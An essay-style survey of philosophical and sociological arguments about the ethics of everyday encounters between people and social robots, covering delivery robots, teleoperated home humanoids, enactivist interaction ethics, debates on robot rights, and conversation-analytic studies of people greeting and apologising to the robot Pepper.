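# Embodied interactionist ethics: whether robots in everyday social life need an ethical framework of their own

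## Social robots and the question of who can be harmed

Embodied interactionist ethics is a loose name for arguments about how people and robots ought to treat each other in everyday life. The arguments come from philosophers of mind, sociologists, scholars of Confucianism and robot researchers, who do not form a school and often disagree. They all suspect that an encounter between a person and a robot can go morally wrong in ways that nobody would notice by studying only one of them. Some also make a claim that is much harder to accept, that people can harm a robot even when it shows none of a human victim's reactions, such as flinching or protesting.

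In *Social Robots and Society*, Nyholm (2023) gives a common definition of a robot as a machine with a body, sensors that take in its surroundings, and motors or other moving parts that let it respond in order to carry out some task. A robot vacuum cleaner qualifies. A *social robot* is a robot built to deal with people through social behaviour such as speech, gaze, gesture or touch. A chatbot is not a social robot, however well it talks, because it has no body. A social robot need not look human. Paro, one of the best known, looks like a baby seal and reacts when someone strokes it.

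Social robots affect people through anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to nonhuman things. In Japan, people held funeral ceremonies for AIBO, Sony's robot dog, when older models could no longer receive updates. Nyholm points out that people with such attachments see the robot as in some sense alive while knowing that it isn't.

### The robots people already meet

The robot a passer-by is most likely to encounter on an American pavement is a food delivery robot. The analyst Dan Ives puts the national fleet at roughly 5,000, according to The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first*. These robots plan their own routes but cannot stand up after a fall, and several operators employ people to monitor them remotely and help when one gets into trouble. A delivery robot is a borderline case of a social robot, since its main job is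 carrying goods. Still, the operator Serve Robotics gives its robots bright white circles for eyes and puts human names on their sides. Its chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that the company had vandalism and public acceptance very much in mind.

Care homes have used Paro to soothe residents, and Pepper, a stylised humanoid, to lead them through physical and mental exercises. Shops have begun to use more lifelike machines. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech designed its U1, which has silicone skin, as an emotional companion for private buyers. Deliveries started in September 2026. The Standard's *Humanoid AI companions disappoint buyers with limited capabilities* reports that UBTech had announced more than 13,000 pre-orders, but that its founder later expected to deliver only 1,500 to 2,000 robots that year, and that most versions cannot walk. The first buyers were businesses. They mainly use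 the U1 to receive visitors and attract customers, for example in car showrooms, according to GeekWeek's *Przełomowy humanoid miał podbić świat. Ruszyły dostawy i jest zaskoczenie*.

The gap between what companies promise and what they have delivered is widest for home robots. 1X (2026), an American company, announced in April that its California factory had started full-scale production of NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid for housework, and that it had sold out its first year's capacity of over 10,000 units in five days. These sales may be only reservations, since a refundable $200 deposit is enough to reserve a robot that costs $20,000. 1X planned to deliver the first units to private customers by the end of 2026, as heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* also reported, but whether any private buyer had one at home by December remains unconfirmed.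 Tesla is further behind and now aims to deliver its own humanoid to customers in late 2027, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*.

People remotely control much of what these household robots do. When the Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO in October 2025, an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything the robot did, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. 1X openly sells this as a feature. For chores that NEO has not learned, the owner can book a session in which a company employee takes control, and light rings where the robot's ears would be change colour while the employee is connected, as SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* explains. Tau Robotics also sends humanoids to clean private homes in San Francisco. Its eight robots, which human operators steer live, had finished almost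 100 cleanings by late October 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco*.

The market for humanoid robots is still small. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold worldwide in 2025, according to Inc. Russia, which adds that many of the buyers wanted them for training data. Most people are therefore more likely to face the moral question about robots with a wheeled robot than with a humanoid that does housework.

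### One shove

Suppose a delivery robot is carrying somebody's dinner along the pavement. A man coming the other way shoves it off the kerb, and it lands on its side and stays there.

The man is a *moral agent*, a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold responsible. He could have stepped aside, and it makes sense to blame him for not doing so. A *moral patient* is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. A being is a moral patient because it has *moral standing*, meaning it counts morally for its own sake. A parcel has no moral standing, although it may matter a great deal to the person waiting for it.

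Philosophers also distinguish harms from wrongs. A harm sets back someone's interests, while a wrong violates what one owes to someone. The two often occur together. If the shove breaks a wheel, the man harms the robot's owner and also wrongs them, because he had no right to cause the loss. If the robot is undamaged and a passer-by has it rolling again within seconds, the owner suffers little or no harm, but the man has still wronged them by shoving their property. If a gust of wind tips the robot over and damages it, the owner is harmed but not wronged.

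The last distinction concerns whom or what one owes a duty to. If the man owes it to the robot not to shove it, he has a *direct duty* to the robot. If he owes this to the owner instead, his duty regarding the robot is *indirect*. The philosopher Vincent Müller, whose view Nyholm summarises, accepts only indirect duties here. He argues that someone who mistreats a robot may wrong an owner who is attached to it, but can no more wrong the robot than they could wrong a pencil or a toaster.

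The robot's owner is the most obvious victim of the shove, and also the legal one, since American police treat such attacks as damage to property. The customer has to wait longer for food. The shove may also affect someone working remotely. A remote supervisor has to deal with the fall, and when an employee is guiding a robot like NEO, a man who pushes and curses it is interfering with the work of someone who may see and hear him. Any account of a person mistreating a robot should therefore be checked for who was controlling it at the time, because a case with a human operator has an ordinary human victim and doesn't settle whether robots themselves can be harmed.

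Bystanders can also be harmed. A toppled robot may block the way for a person in a wheelchair, and some people hate to see a robot attacked. The Business Times reports that Jag Gonzalez set a fallen delivery robot upright in downtown Los Angeles, then three hours later saw another pedestrian attacking the same robot and tried to stop him.

Robert Sparrow, another philosopher whom Nyholm discusses, argues that cruel treatment of a robot, such as kicking a robot dog, can reflect poorly on a person's character. This does not yet show that the man who shoves the robot harms himself, because an act can reveal a bad character without making it worse. To show that, one would need evidence that shoving robots makes him more callous, which is a question for psychologists. Sparrow also thinks that treating a robot well cannot reflect well on anyone, so Gonzalez would earn no credit for his kindness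 to the machine, whatever he might deserve for helping its customer.

A shared practice may be harmed too. People get along on a crowded pavement because they give way, wait and keep their hands to themselves, and a shove weakens that arrangement a little even if the thing shoved feels nothing. A practice has no interests, so "harm to a practice" must be shorthand for harm to the people who rely on it. It is also far from obvious which side is doing the damage. In Philadelphia, police arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired teacher, for standing in the path of a delivery robot and refusing to move. They charged her with disturbing public order, according to Mediafax's *Pensionară de 78 de ani, încătușată deoarece a blocat un robot*. Marvin saw herself as defending human couriers whose work the robots were taking. On her account, it was the robot's presence on the pavement that needed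 justifying. The section on robots obstructed and attacked in public places covers research on such confrontations.

A shove can clearly damage the robot itself, as a fall can damage a bicycle. Whether it can *harm* the robot depends on whether the robot has interests that the shove could set back, and the word "agent" causes much confusion here. In a weak sense, an agent is anything that acts towards goals. The delivery robot is an agent in this sense because it senses the street and adjusts its route to reach a customer. A shove that defeats this goal would then count as "harm to an agent", but that claim commits us to little, since an open window can defeat a thermostat's goal in a similar way. In a stronger sense, harm to an agent means harm to something that others can wrong, and the dispute is over whether robots can be harmed in this sense.

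Even if a robot might one day be a moral agent, it would not follow that people could wrong it. Luciano Floridi, in Nyholm's account, holds that robots can be moral agents but not moral patients. If he is right, a robot could do wrong even though no one could wrong it. An argument that people can wrong a robot therefore has to show that the robot is a moral patient, not just that it pursues goals or can act rightly and wrongly.

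### Three claims that can come apart

Writers in this area tend to run together three claims that are better kept separate.

- **The interaction claim:** interactions with robots have morally relevant features that one misses by looking only at the robot or only at the human.
- **The agent-harm claim:** a harm done to a robot in an interaction can count as a harm to an agent, even if the robot does not respond as a human would.
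- **The framework claim:** existing ethical theories cannot handle such interactions, so ethics needs a distinct framework.

The attack that Gonzalez tried to stop illustrates the interaction claim. The attacker crouched down, looked the robot in its LED eyes, told it "You suck" and kicked it once more. An engineer could find the dent and estimate the force of the kick from a film of the man's leg, but neither would show that he had first addressed the robot as one addresses somebody one despises, or that its designers had given it a face for people to look into. A sceptic can answer that all of this is in the man's head and that a full enough account of his attitudes would leave nothing out. One reply comes from the enactive approach, which traces minds to a living body's activity in sustaining itself and dealing with its surroundings, and which locates meaning in the exchange between participants.

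In the agent-harm claim, "agent" has to be read in the strong sense, since the weak sense makes the claim trivial. People can be harmed without responding, so the clause about responses is less odd than it first sounds. A patient under anaesthetic does not cry out when the surgeon cuts the wrong nerve, but is still harmed. The fallen delivery robot's silence therefore doesn't prove that it wasn't harmed. But a victim's response is normally the best evidence of harm, so anyone who makes the agent-harm claim has to offer some other evidence. This is easy for the patient, whose life after the operation will be worse without the nerve.

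The claims are logically independent. Someone could accept the interaction claim and reject the other two. She would think the kick accompanied by "You suck" is morally uglier than the same kick at a litter bin, and that we can see why only by looking at the encounter. She would also think nobody receives the contempt, because there is nobody in the machine. And she would see no need for a new theory, because virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express and build, already deals extensively with contempt.

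A person can also accept the agent-harm claim alone. If a future robot felt pain but showed no outward sign of it, a utilitarian, who judges acts by the welfare they produce, would add the pain to the total and carry on as before. The encounter would have no special importance, since the pain would count just as much if a falling branch had caused it. Someone else might think that existing theories fail for machines that engineers can copy and reset, because those theories assume beings with one body and one life. That person would accept the framework claim but need not believe that shoving a robot harms it or that the encounter has moral features of its own.

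One can even accept both the interaction claim and the agent-harm claim while denying that ethics needs a new framework. Christopher Wareham, whom Nyholm also cites, applies to robots an idea from Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition that long predates them: we become persons through other persons. On his view, a social robot could become a person in the same way if people treated it as one and welcomed it into the moral community. Nyholm cautiously suggests that ethics may have to extend or update its existing theories, which would be a much smaller change than replacing them.

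The claims are independent, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Gonzalez's dismay at seeing the robot kicked may help show that something morally important happens in such encounters, but it is not evidence that the kick left the robot worse off.

### The usual starting point

Most philosophers who ask whether people can wrong a robot begin with the robot's properties. Nyholm sorts their views by how much they require of the machine. On the most demanding view, the robot must actually have a morally relevant property such as sentience, the capacity to feel. Most authors doubt that any current robot meets this condition, though some expect that future robots could. John Danaher requires only that a robot consistently behave like beings with moral standing. People should then give it moral consideration, whatever is going on inside it. Carissa Véliz rejects this because, in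 her view, a machine without consciousness or feelings is a "moral zombie" that can be neither a moral agent nor a moral patient. Sparrow requires only that a robot can represent something of moral importance, so he can condemn kicking a robot without granting it any moral standing.

The fallen delivery robot does badly on the first two tests. Nobody has shown that it feels anything, and a machine that lies where it fell behaves very little like an injured animal or person. Danaher's test is easier for robots to meet than a requirement of sentience, but it doesn't help with the hardest part of the agent-harm claim, because it bases moral standing on behaviour, which that claim sets aside. On the relational view, moral standing arises from how people relate to a being, not from properties it already has. The dispute over the mistreated robot gardener will test this view.

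Interactionists object that a person on the pavement encounters a robot that blocks the way, yields or turns its eyes on him, rather than a list of properties. They argue that much of what is morally at stake takes shape as the two adjust to each other. In their view, settling the robot's inner nature first would delay judgment of these encounters until philosophers agree about consciousness, even though people and robots meet in the street every day.

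## The enactive proposal to judge interactions and not only individuals

An ethics centred on embodied encounters already exists in outline, although its founders were thinking of people, not robots. In *Emotion and ethics*, Colombetti and Torrance (2009) argued that we should judge how an interaction goes as well as how each person in it behaves. They built on *participatory sense-making*, an idea about how people come to understand each other, from De Jaegher and Di Paolo's *Participatory Sense-Making* (2007).

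### How an interaction gets a life of its own

De Jaegher and Di Paolo start from living things. A cell consists of processes that keep one another going. Its membrane holds the chemistry in, and the chemistry rebuilds the membrane. If either stopped, the other would soon run down. They call such a system *autonomous*, and its condition *precarious*, because the parts last only as long as the whole keeps working. Engineers who call a delivery robot "autonomous" use the word in a much weaker sense, meaning only that the robot steers itself.

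A precarious system's surroundings matter to it. Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium needs it to stay alive. Without the bacterium, the sugar would be only a chemical in the water. Enactivists use the term *sense-making* for dealing with the world as something that matters to oneself, and they think human thought and feeling are elaborate forms of it.

When two sense-makers meet, their movements start to coordinate, often without either intending it. Even two pendulum clocks on the same wall fall into step through tiny vibrations. Schmidt and O'Brien asked pairs of volunteers to swing pendulums without synchronising. The pairs managed this while they were not looking at each other, but tended to fall into step once they could look.

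The standard example of an autonomous interaction is two people who meet in a narrow corridor. Each steps aside to let the other pass, but both choose the same side and end up face to face again. Both then move to the other side, with the same result. Their attempts to get past each other keep them there. Neither person's intentions account for this, so an explanation has to describe the pattern between them. The interaction is autonomous in this sense, though only relatively, because either person can end it by standing still. Participatory sense-making occurs when coordination changes how each participant makes sense of the situation and lets them reach meanings that neither could have reached alone.

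As part of their evidence, De Jaegher and Di Paolo cite an experiment by Murray and Trevarthen in which mothers and babies interacted through a live video link. When the experimenters replaced the live picture with a recording of the mother from earlier in the interaction, the babies became seriously upset. Her face was as expressive as before, but she no longer responded to what the baby was doing. This is good evidence that babies care about an ongoing exchange and not just about a friendly face. It is weaker evidence that the exchange has any autonomy, since a baby might become upset simply because he notices that his mother's smiles no longer follow his own.

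Both participants must also remain autonomous throughout. De Jaegher and Di Paolo write that if one of them lost autonomy, the other would be dealing with a tool, an object or a problem, and the encounter would no longer be social.

### From the corridor to the care home

Colombetti and Torrance object that the main ethical theories all focus on the individual agent. Consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism, concerns the results a person should bring about, duty ethics the rules she should follow, and virtue ethics the character she should develop. On each of these theories, the moral life of a group is the sum of what its members separately do or are. But what we do in an encounter, and what it means morally, depends partly on how the encounter develops, which no participant controls alone. They conclude that if some of the moral meaning comes from the interaction, we should judge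 the interaction too.

On this account, even the encounter in the corridor has some moral content. Chance has forced two strangers into an awkward closeness. Each trusts the other not to push past and not to treat a wrong step as an attack, and each renews that trust by stepping aside again. A conversation gives people more ways to respond to each other. When a creationist and a Darwinist start arguing, they may defend fixed positions, or they may listen and admit doubts. Even if both came with a plan, which they do depends largely on how each responds to the other's last remark.

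Colombetti and Torrance take their main case from a handbook for carers by Perrin and May. Audrey has fairly advanced dementia and can say only a few phrases. At mealtime, a care assistant spoons food into her mouth while looking out of the window. Audrey looks left and right for a face, and is still looking when the assistant stands up and wipes her mouth. Later that afternoon a new volunteer, described in the handbook as "a punk", sits on a low stool with her face close to Audrey's. She gives Audrey sips of tea and sometimes strokes her face. The two beam at each other without a word, and Audrey nuzzles in for more.

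Colombetti and Torrance think it superficial to blame the assistant and praise the volunteer, as most people would. They suggest that both participants contributed to the first meal going wrong, because Audrey's search for contact and the assistant's avoidance of it reinforced each other, and that earlier meals may have set the pattern. They also think the two women created the happiness of the second meeting together. They seem right about the second meeting. Someone who only admires the volunteer's kindness treats Audrey as its lucky recipient and misses how Audrey's beaming and nuzzling helped to keep the exchange going.

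The volunteer also illustrates an older enactive idea. Francisco Varela, a founder of the approach, argued that much of ethics consists of skilled, immediate responses, such as rushing to help at a street accident, and that philosophers overrate deliberate reasoning from principles. The volunteer responded well without any training or rule to apply.

Colombetti and Torrance argue for humility. If people help to shape one another's behaviour, then we share ownership of some of the behaviour we dislike in others, and they share ownership of some of the behaviour we are proud of in ourselves. They conclude that we should attend less to blame and praise and more to the quality of the interaction. They also conjecture, more boldly, that making sense of things together is always an ethical activity.

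None of this amounts to the framework claim. Colombetti and Torrance offer their approach as a supplement to remedy "some deficiencies and silences" in the older theories, and they say they do not want to replace those theories. A utilitarian could accept most of what they say about Audrey by counting her frustration at the first meal and her joy at the second, and would learn from them to consider the exchange of glances as well as the food.

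### Who is to blame for the first meal

Van Grunsven (2018), in *Enactivism, second-person engagement and personal responsibility*, objects that shared responsibility need not displace personal responsibility. She is sympathetic to the enactive approach and agrees that philosophers have sometimes treated our actions as more fully our own than they are. But she finds Colombetti and Torrance's reading of Audrey's first meal inconsistent. They say that the assistant treated Audrey as a "her" and not as a "you". Van Grunsven argues that, if so, the two were not engaged with each other in the way that participatory sense-making requires, yet the explanation of the meal relies on their mutual engagement.

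Her moral objection is more serious. If everyone in an interaction contributes to how it goes, and that is a reason to hold back from blame, the same reasoning applies to violent crime. Someone could then describe a rape victim as having played an equal part in her own degradation.

Van Grunsven draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who argued that resentment, gratitude and guilt are part of dealing with someone as a person. If a waiter ignores you and you suspect racism, you resent it, and in doing so you treat him as someone who owes you better. If you then learn that he is new and has not yet learned to scan a room, the resentment no longer fits. Excuses like this make sense only because people are normally answerable for how they treat us. Strawson used this point to argue that determinism, the thesis that earlier causes fix everything we do, would not excuse everybody, because an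 exception cannot apply to every case. Van Grunsven thinks that Colombetti and Torrance come close to the mistake Strawson identified. Severe burnout may excuse an assistant, but merely having taken part in an interaction does not.

She finds further support among care ethicists, who also see people as dependent on one another from birth and conclude that this dependence makes us responsible for more. The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, argues that people who deal closely with someone like Sesha notice capacities that a detached observer would miss. Kittay describes a man in Sesha's group home, who had also been diagnosed with a severe disability, howling with grief minutes after learning that his father had died. On this view, the assistant was at fault for not looking.

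Some enactivists reply that this criticism misunderstands the proposal. They argue that nobody in an encounter fully controls their own behaviour, let alone the other person's, but that people can still be accountable without full control. They add that feeling resentment does not show that we ought to feel it, and that people can train themselves to react differently. Colombetti and Torrance allow for this reply, since they describe the appraisal of individuals as "obviously important in ethics".

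The two sides are partly answering different questions. Appraising the interaction helps to explain why the meal went badly. Colombetti and Torrance mention that the assistant may have been tired at the end of a long shift, and a manager who merely replaced her might find the next tired assistant doing the same. But that does not make Audrey and the assistant equally answerable, since the assistant could have looked up, whereas Audrey was already looking for her. Van Grunsven is therefore right about blame. The distinction also matters for robots. If a delivery robot and a pedestrian collide because both swerved the same way, the operator should not escape responsibility by pointing out that the collision emerged from their interaction.

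### What makes a norm a moral one

The walkers in the corridor follow several norms at once, including the custom of keeping to one side and the moral requirement not to shove people. Colombetti and Torrance do not explain what makes a norm moral rather than customary, so it is unclear when an awkward interaction is also morally bad.

Some later enactivists base moral norms on the body's vulnerability. Living beings can be injured, change permanently and die. Human beings also depend on others for much of what makes them who they are, as a father depends on having children to look after. These enactivists argue that moral norms apply wherever one person can irrevocably change another's life. At a minimum, people must not reduce each other's ability to maintain and develop their own identities. This requirement is universal, though communities differ over what it involves in practice.

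The proposal explains why a carer has to take more care with Audrey than with a healthy adult, because a healthy adult has many other ways to make up for an unfriendly lunch. It also implies that a social interaction can be morally terrible. Someone who manipulates his partner and cuts her off from her friends is still interacting with her as long as she has some autonomy left, and he wrongs her by reducing that autonomy.

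Minor wrongs are harder for the proposal to explain. A man who lies to a stranger about the time of the last bus wrongs her, but he is unlikely to change her life irrevocably. Our vulnerability also does not establish that others ought to protect us. Defenders of the proposal answer that human beings need to belong to a community, and that belonging involves relationships in which people take responsibility for each other. This gives a person a reason to look after her neighbours, but much less reason to look after outsiders, whom moral norms are also supposed to protect.

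### Whether a robot can take part

Suppose a pedestrian and a delivery robot meet head-on and dodge to the same side three times running. To someone watching from a window above, this would look just like the encounter in the corridor. The two are coordinating, but that isn't enough for participatory sense-making, since clocks can coordinate too. Something has to matter to both participants, and nothing seems to matter to the robot. Its parts are not precarious in the enactive sense, since a wheel lasts perfectly well on a shelf. A robot with a flat battery will start up again when someone charges it, whereas an animal that goes without energy for long enough dies. By De Jaegher and Di Paolo's own condition, then, the pedestrian is dealing with an object.

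Robots might eventually meet this condition, because it concerns how a system is organised, not what it is made of. De Jaegher and Di Paolo also allow that autonomy may arise above the level of metabolism, for example in patterns of perception and movement. An engineer might one day build a machine that has to keep itself going and would fall apart if it failed. Until then, anyone who wants to treat robots as full participants has to weaken the condition, and it is hard to see how to do that without also counting clocks as participants.

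Enactive ethics supports only half of the agent-harm claim. It locates harm in what happens to a vulnerable being's life, whether or not the victim responds. But the same reasoning counts against the other half, that the harmed agent could be a present-day robot, since such a robot has no life of its own to lose. Torrance later defended a realist view of moral standing, which the section on the mistreated robot gardener discusses.

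The interaction claim does better, because the pedestrian still makes sense of the encounter even if the robot doesn't, and how she does so may depend on the robot's moves. An encounter with a household robot such as NEO fully meets the condition when a company employee steers the robot, since two living people are then interacting through a machine, much as the mothers and babies did through their video link. A robot that ran on its own could presumably learn to respond as promptly as those mothers. If a baby were content with it, that would show that people can feel engaged with a partner that has nothing at stake.

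### The argument from embodiment against robot rights

Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, use much the same theory to reject the whole debate about whether robots should have rights. They argue that robots are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights, whereas someone who argues that robots should be denied rights still treats them as candidates.

Birhane and van Dijk start from what it is to be human. They say many engineers picture the mind as something like software that runs on a body. If that were right, someone could in principle build an artificial person, and there would be no reason to deny it rights. Birhane and van Dijk accept this inference but reject the picture of the mind behind it. They argue that to be human is to live through a body in a world of other people, and that things get their meaning within that life. A park bench, for example, means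 something different to a skateboarder than to a homeless person. Tools can even extend the body, as a cane does for a blind person. They see robots, like the bench and the cane, as things through which people deal with the world. Robots may be closely involved in our lives, but the relation is not symmetrical, because they have no such life of their own.

The same reasoning leads Birhane and van Dijk to oppose writers on both sides of the debate. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has argued that we should treat robots as slaves so that concern for machines does not distract us from human well-being. Birhane and van Dijk also put human well-being first, but they reject the word "slave" because calling something a slave already means thinking of it as a being that could be dehumanised.

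Birhane and van Dijk also reject the arguments of two philosophers who are more open to robot rights, Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel. They read Coeckelbergh as holding that seeing a robot as an intelligent other is as valid as seeing it as a mere machine. They answer that our close involvement with technologies makes them part of our lives but does not give them lives of their own. Gunkel points out that people have often denied rights to others, such as women and slaves, by defining them as less than human, and he suspects that the refusal to consider rights for robots follows the same logic. Birhane and van Dijk think this comparison degrades the people in it, because we condemn the treatment of slaves on the grounds that their owners used them as instruments, and a robot is a prime example of an instrument.

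Birhane and van Dijk use Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments to show who could suffer when people abuse robots. Milgram's participants gave what they believed were painful electric shocks to a man who was really an actor. The actor was unharmed, but some participants suffered badly. One checked the death notices in the local newspaper for fear that he had killed the man. Birhane and van Dijk compare the robot to the actor. In their view, if someone treats a robot as a slave, the only possible victims are that person, who has become a slave owner, and perhaps a society in which such conduct becomes normal. They also accept something like an indirect duty to look after robots, as we look after other things that somebody worked hard to make or gave us as a present.

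The comparison with Milgram can't show that kicking a robot does it no harm. His actor was unharmed because nobody gave him a shock, whereas someone who kicks a robot really does kick it. The comparison fits a robot that merely acts out pain, but the claim that the kick is harmless has to rest on the argument about embodiment. Birhane and van Dijk are more cautious there. They say that no existing robot comes close to being the kind of being humans are, and they doubt that any ever will. They also believe that animals are the right kind of being to have rights. A lived body seems to be what matters to them, and a machine that had one would reopen the question.

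They also think that talk of robot rights diverts attention from harms that machines already do to people, especially the least privileged, through biased systems, exploited labour and the erosion of privacy. They want the people who design, sell and deploy these systems to take responsibility. They argue that even if they are wrong about future machines, their disbelief does less harm than the recurring optimism about imaginary ones. This is a reason to work on other problems first if attention to robots really does come at the expense of attention to people, but it is not evidence about whether anyone can wrong a robot. Household robots do give the worry some force, because someone who wonders whether NEO deserves courtesy may forget to ask about the working conditions of the employee who steers it, or how much of the owner's home that employee can see.

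### Studying robots as participants

Fantasia, Brinck and Balkenius draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same theory in *Making Sense with Social Robots*, a position paper for a 2022 workshop. They propose that researchers study exchanges between people and robots as participatory sense-making, the moment-by-moment process in which the two parties work out what they are doing together. Many earlier researchers had asked which features of a robot, such as its appearance or conversational skill, lead people to treat it socially. Kahn and colleagues had gone further by identifying patterns in how children dealt with a robot called Robovie, including introductions, taking turns in a game and recovering from mistakes. Fantasia and colleagues want researchers to study sense-making as well.

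The enactive proposal includes an imagined case in which a robot accompanies an elderly woman to the shops. She leans on its arm and can take only small steps. As they reach a zebra crossing, a car is approaching fast. The robot might lean its head forward to judge the car's speed and see whether the driver has noticed them, while the driver tries to tell whether they mean to cross. What happens next depends on the robot, the woman and the driver, so a study of the robot alone, or of the woman's attitude to it, would not explain it.

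For example, Satake and colleagues tested a robot in a shopping mall that approached passers-by, identified their reactions and turned its body in response. It did significantly better than robots with simpler methods of approach. This shows that well-timed responses make encounters with robots go more smoothly, but not that the robot was making sense of anything.

Fantasia and colleagues concede that popular robots such as Nao and Pepper could not interact nearly as spontaneously as humans do. Later robots may well manage it, but greater skill would not remove the enactive objection, because a robot could read the driver's face faster than any human and still have nothing at stake at the crossing. Fantasia and colleagues quote a definition of social interaction that requires at least two autonomous agents, and they leave open which criteria a robot would have to meet to count as one.

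Their proposal therefore works best as advice about method. Researchers can record a whole exchange and examine how each move responds to the one before it without first deciding what the robot is. The advice misleads only if someone reads a moral description into their request that designers think of robots and humans as participants "of equal standing". A moral description would have to reflect that the woman may die if the robot misjudges the car, while the robot will need repairs.

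## Whether a robot's greeting has to be answered

A robot in a hotel lobby turns its head towards a guest and says hello. She knows that it is a machine and that nothing bad will happen if she walks on, but she may still feel that she ought to answer. If encounters with robots have moral features of their own, some trace of them should appear even here, where there is no risk of injury or property damage.

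### What a hello demands

Ethnomethodology is the study of how people keep order in everyday exchanges. Its founder, the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel, wanted to know how people make their actions understandable to one another from moment to moment. In the early 1970s Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed this interest into conversation analysis, the turn-by-turn study of recorded talk.

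Greetings come in pairs. A woman who passes a neighbour in silence may just be thinking about something else. But if he has said hello first, her silence is a missing reply, and he will look for an explanation, perhaps that she did not hear him or is still cross with him. Ethnomethodologists call her *accountable* for her silence, meaning that others can expect her to have a reason for it. This makes the expectation of a reply normative, and not just a prediction about what she will do.

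Garfinkel had his students break such expectations on purpose. When an acquaintance waved and asked one of them "How are you?", the student asked in what respect, suggesting health, finances or schoolwork. The acquaintance went red and said he had only been trying to be polite.

Jarske, Raudaskoski and Kaipainen applied this thinking to robots in *The "social" of the socially interactive robot* (2020). A robot that speaks and gestures draws people into practices that already have norms, so someone who hears a robot's greeting may feel a moral obligation to return it. They thought designers were overlooking such effects and proposed using ethnomethodology to study them. Their claim is about what people experience, and it leaves open whether that person owes the robot anything.

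### Apologising to Pepper

In *Situations of Group-Robot Interaction*, Jarske, Raudaskoski and colleagues (2025) analysed video of eight students from a robotics course who visited the humanoid Pepper in 2022. Pepper was in an idle mode, responding to some of what people did without following a script. A student named Amy waved and said "hi". Pepper said "hi" back, then said it again, and Amy answered "hi how are you". After two seconds of silence, another student, Zoe, said "hello", and Pepper said "hello" back.

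Amy answered a robot's greeting here, but she was testing what the machine could do, so her reply is poor evidence that she felt obliged. The students' reaction when Pepper failed to reply is more informative. Amy asked where it was from, and 4.6 seconds passed without an answer. Between people, this would have been awkward or rude, but the students took no offence. Mia joked that it was "like, 'I don't know'", and a little later another student tried the same question. When Zoe asked what Pepper liked, it replied "sorry, I can't for the moment". Everyone laughed, and Zoe told it, "it's okay. I can't either".

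Jarske and colleagues compare speaking to a robot in this way to pulling a slot machine's lever. They call it "robot speak" and distinguish it from ordinary talk, in which both sides treat each other as partners. The students hoped Pepper would reply but did not treat it as obliged to, whereas Garfinkel's acquaintance treated the student as obliged to give a normal answer.

The best evidence for the 2020 argument comes from an encounter that involved no greeting. Mia had been examining Pepper as a piece of equipment, leaning close to its face to find out whether it had a camera in its mouth. As she straightened up, Pepper's head turned towards her, and she stepped back at once and said "oh god sorry". The apology followed her question about the camera without a pause, so she did not stop to think. Jarske and colleagues argue that Pepper's movement made her see her inspection as intrusive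 and herself as answerable for it.

In her doctoral thesis, *Strange Machines*, Jarske (2025) distinguishes the "fundamental sociality" of human beings from "feature sociality", which designers produce when they turn human social behaviour into features of a machine. Pepper's movable head is such a feature. Mia's apology, by contrast, came from her lifelong practice in dealing with people.

One apology, made with a researcher in the room, cannot show how common such reactions are. Mia was laughing about it within seconds, and people also apologise to chairs they bump into. Still, the episode gives the interaction claim some support. Mia apologised because Pepper's head turned just as she was finishing her inspection. Someone who knew only that Pepper turns its head, or only that Mia was studying robotics, would not have expected her to apologise. A sceptic could fairly say that the embarrassment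 was all Mia's, but would still need the timing of the robot's movement to explain it.

### Face

Mia behaved as if Pepper had caught her being rude. The sociologist Erving Goffman spent much of his career studying the rules that make such moments embarrassing. He argued that face-to-face encounters have their own order, the *interaction order*, which sociologists can study separately from institutions such as the law or the economy. Wherever people are close enough to react to one another, they follow shared rules about who may stare, approach, speak or interrupt. These rules allow strangers to share a lift without negotiating first.

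Many of the rules protect *face*, the public self-image that a person claims in an encounter and can keep only if others support it. A speaker who forgets his words loses face, so a tactful audience pretends not to notice. A man who says hello presents himself as someone worth answering, and if his neighbour walks past without a word, she publicly denies that he is.

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson later divided face into two kinds. A person's *positive face* is her self-image and her desire that others approve of it. Her *negative face* is her claim to act freely and without others imposing on her.

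### A theory of social agency for robots

Robot researchers often call their machines "social agents" without defining the term. Jackson and Williams defined it in 2021 in *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*. They begin with the *level of abstraction*, which they take from Floridi and J. W. Sanders. A level of abstraction is the set of things an observer can take into account about a system. The hotel guest can see the robot move and hear its voice, while its developer also knows the algorithms that select its actions. Jackson and Williams argue that people who disagree about whether a robot is an agent are often just considering it at different levels of abstraction.

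At any given level, something is an agent if it meets three conditions:

- **Interactivity:** it can act on its surroundings, and they can act on it.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without this being a direct response to an interaction.
- **Adaptability:** interactions can change the rules by which it moves from one state to another, so that in a broad sense it learns.

At the guest's level, a lobby robot can meet all three tests. At the developer's level, it fails the adaptability test because fixed code determines even how it learns, so it is not an agent. Jackson and Williams add a level in between, for an observer who knows the system's main parts, including any human operator, but not how each part works. Their example is SnackBot, which delivered snacks in a workplace for several months. It moved by itself, but a person chose its destinations and picked its remarks from prepared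 scripts. SnackBot was a social agent to the people who ordered snacks, but someone who knew about the operator would not count the robot as an agent in its own right.

Jackson and Williams define a *social action* as any action that threatens or affirms someone's face, and a *social agent* as an agent that can perform one. A greeting qualifies because addressing someone slightly affirms her positive face, by treating her as worth addressing, and slightly threatens her negative face, by taking up her time. The robot's hello is therefore a social action at the guest's level, whether or not the robot intends anything by it. Jackson and Williams deliberately leave intentions out of their definition because users cannot observe them.

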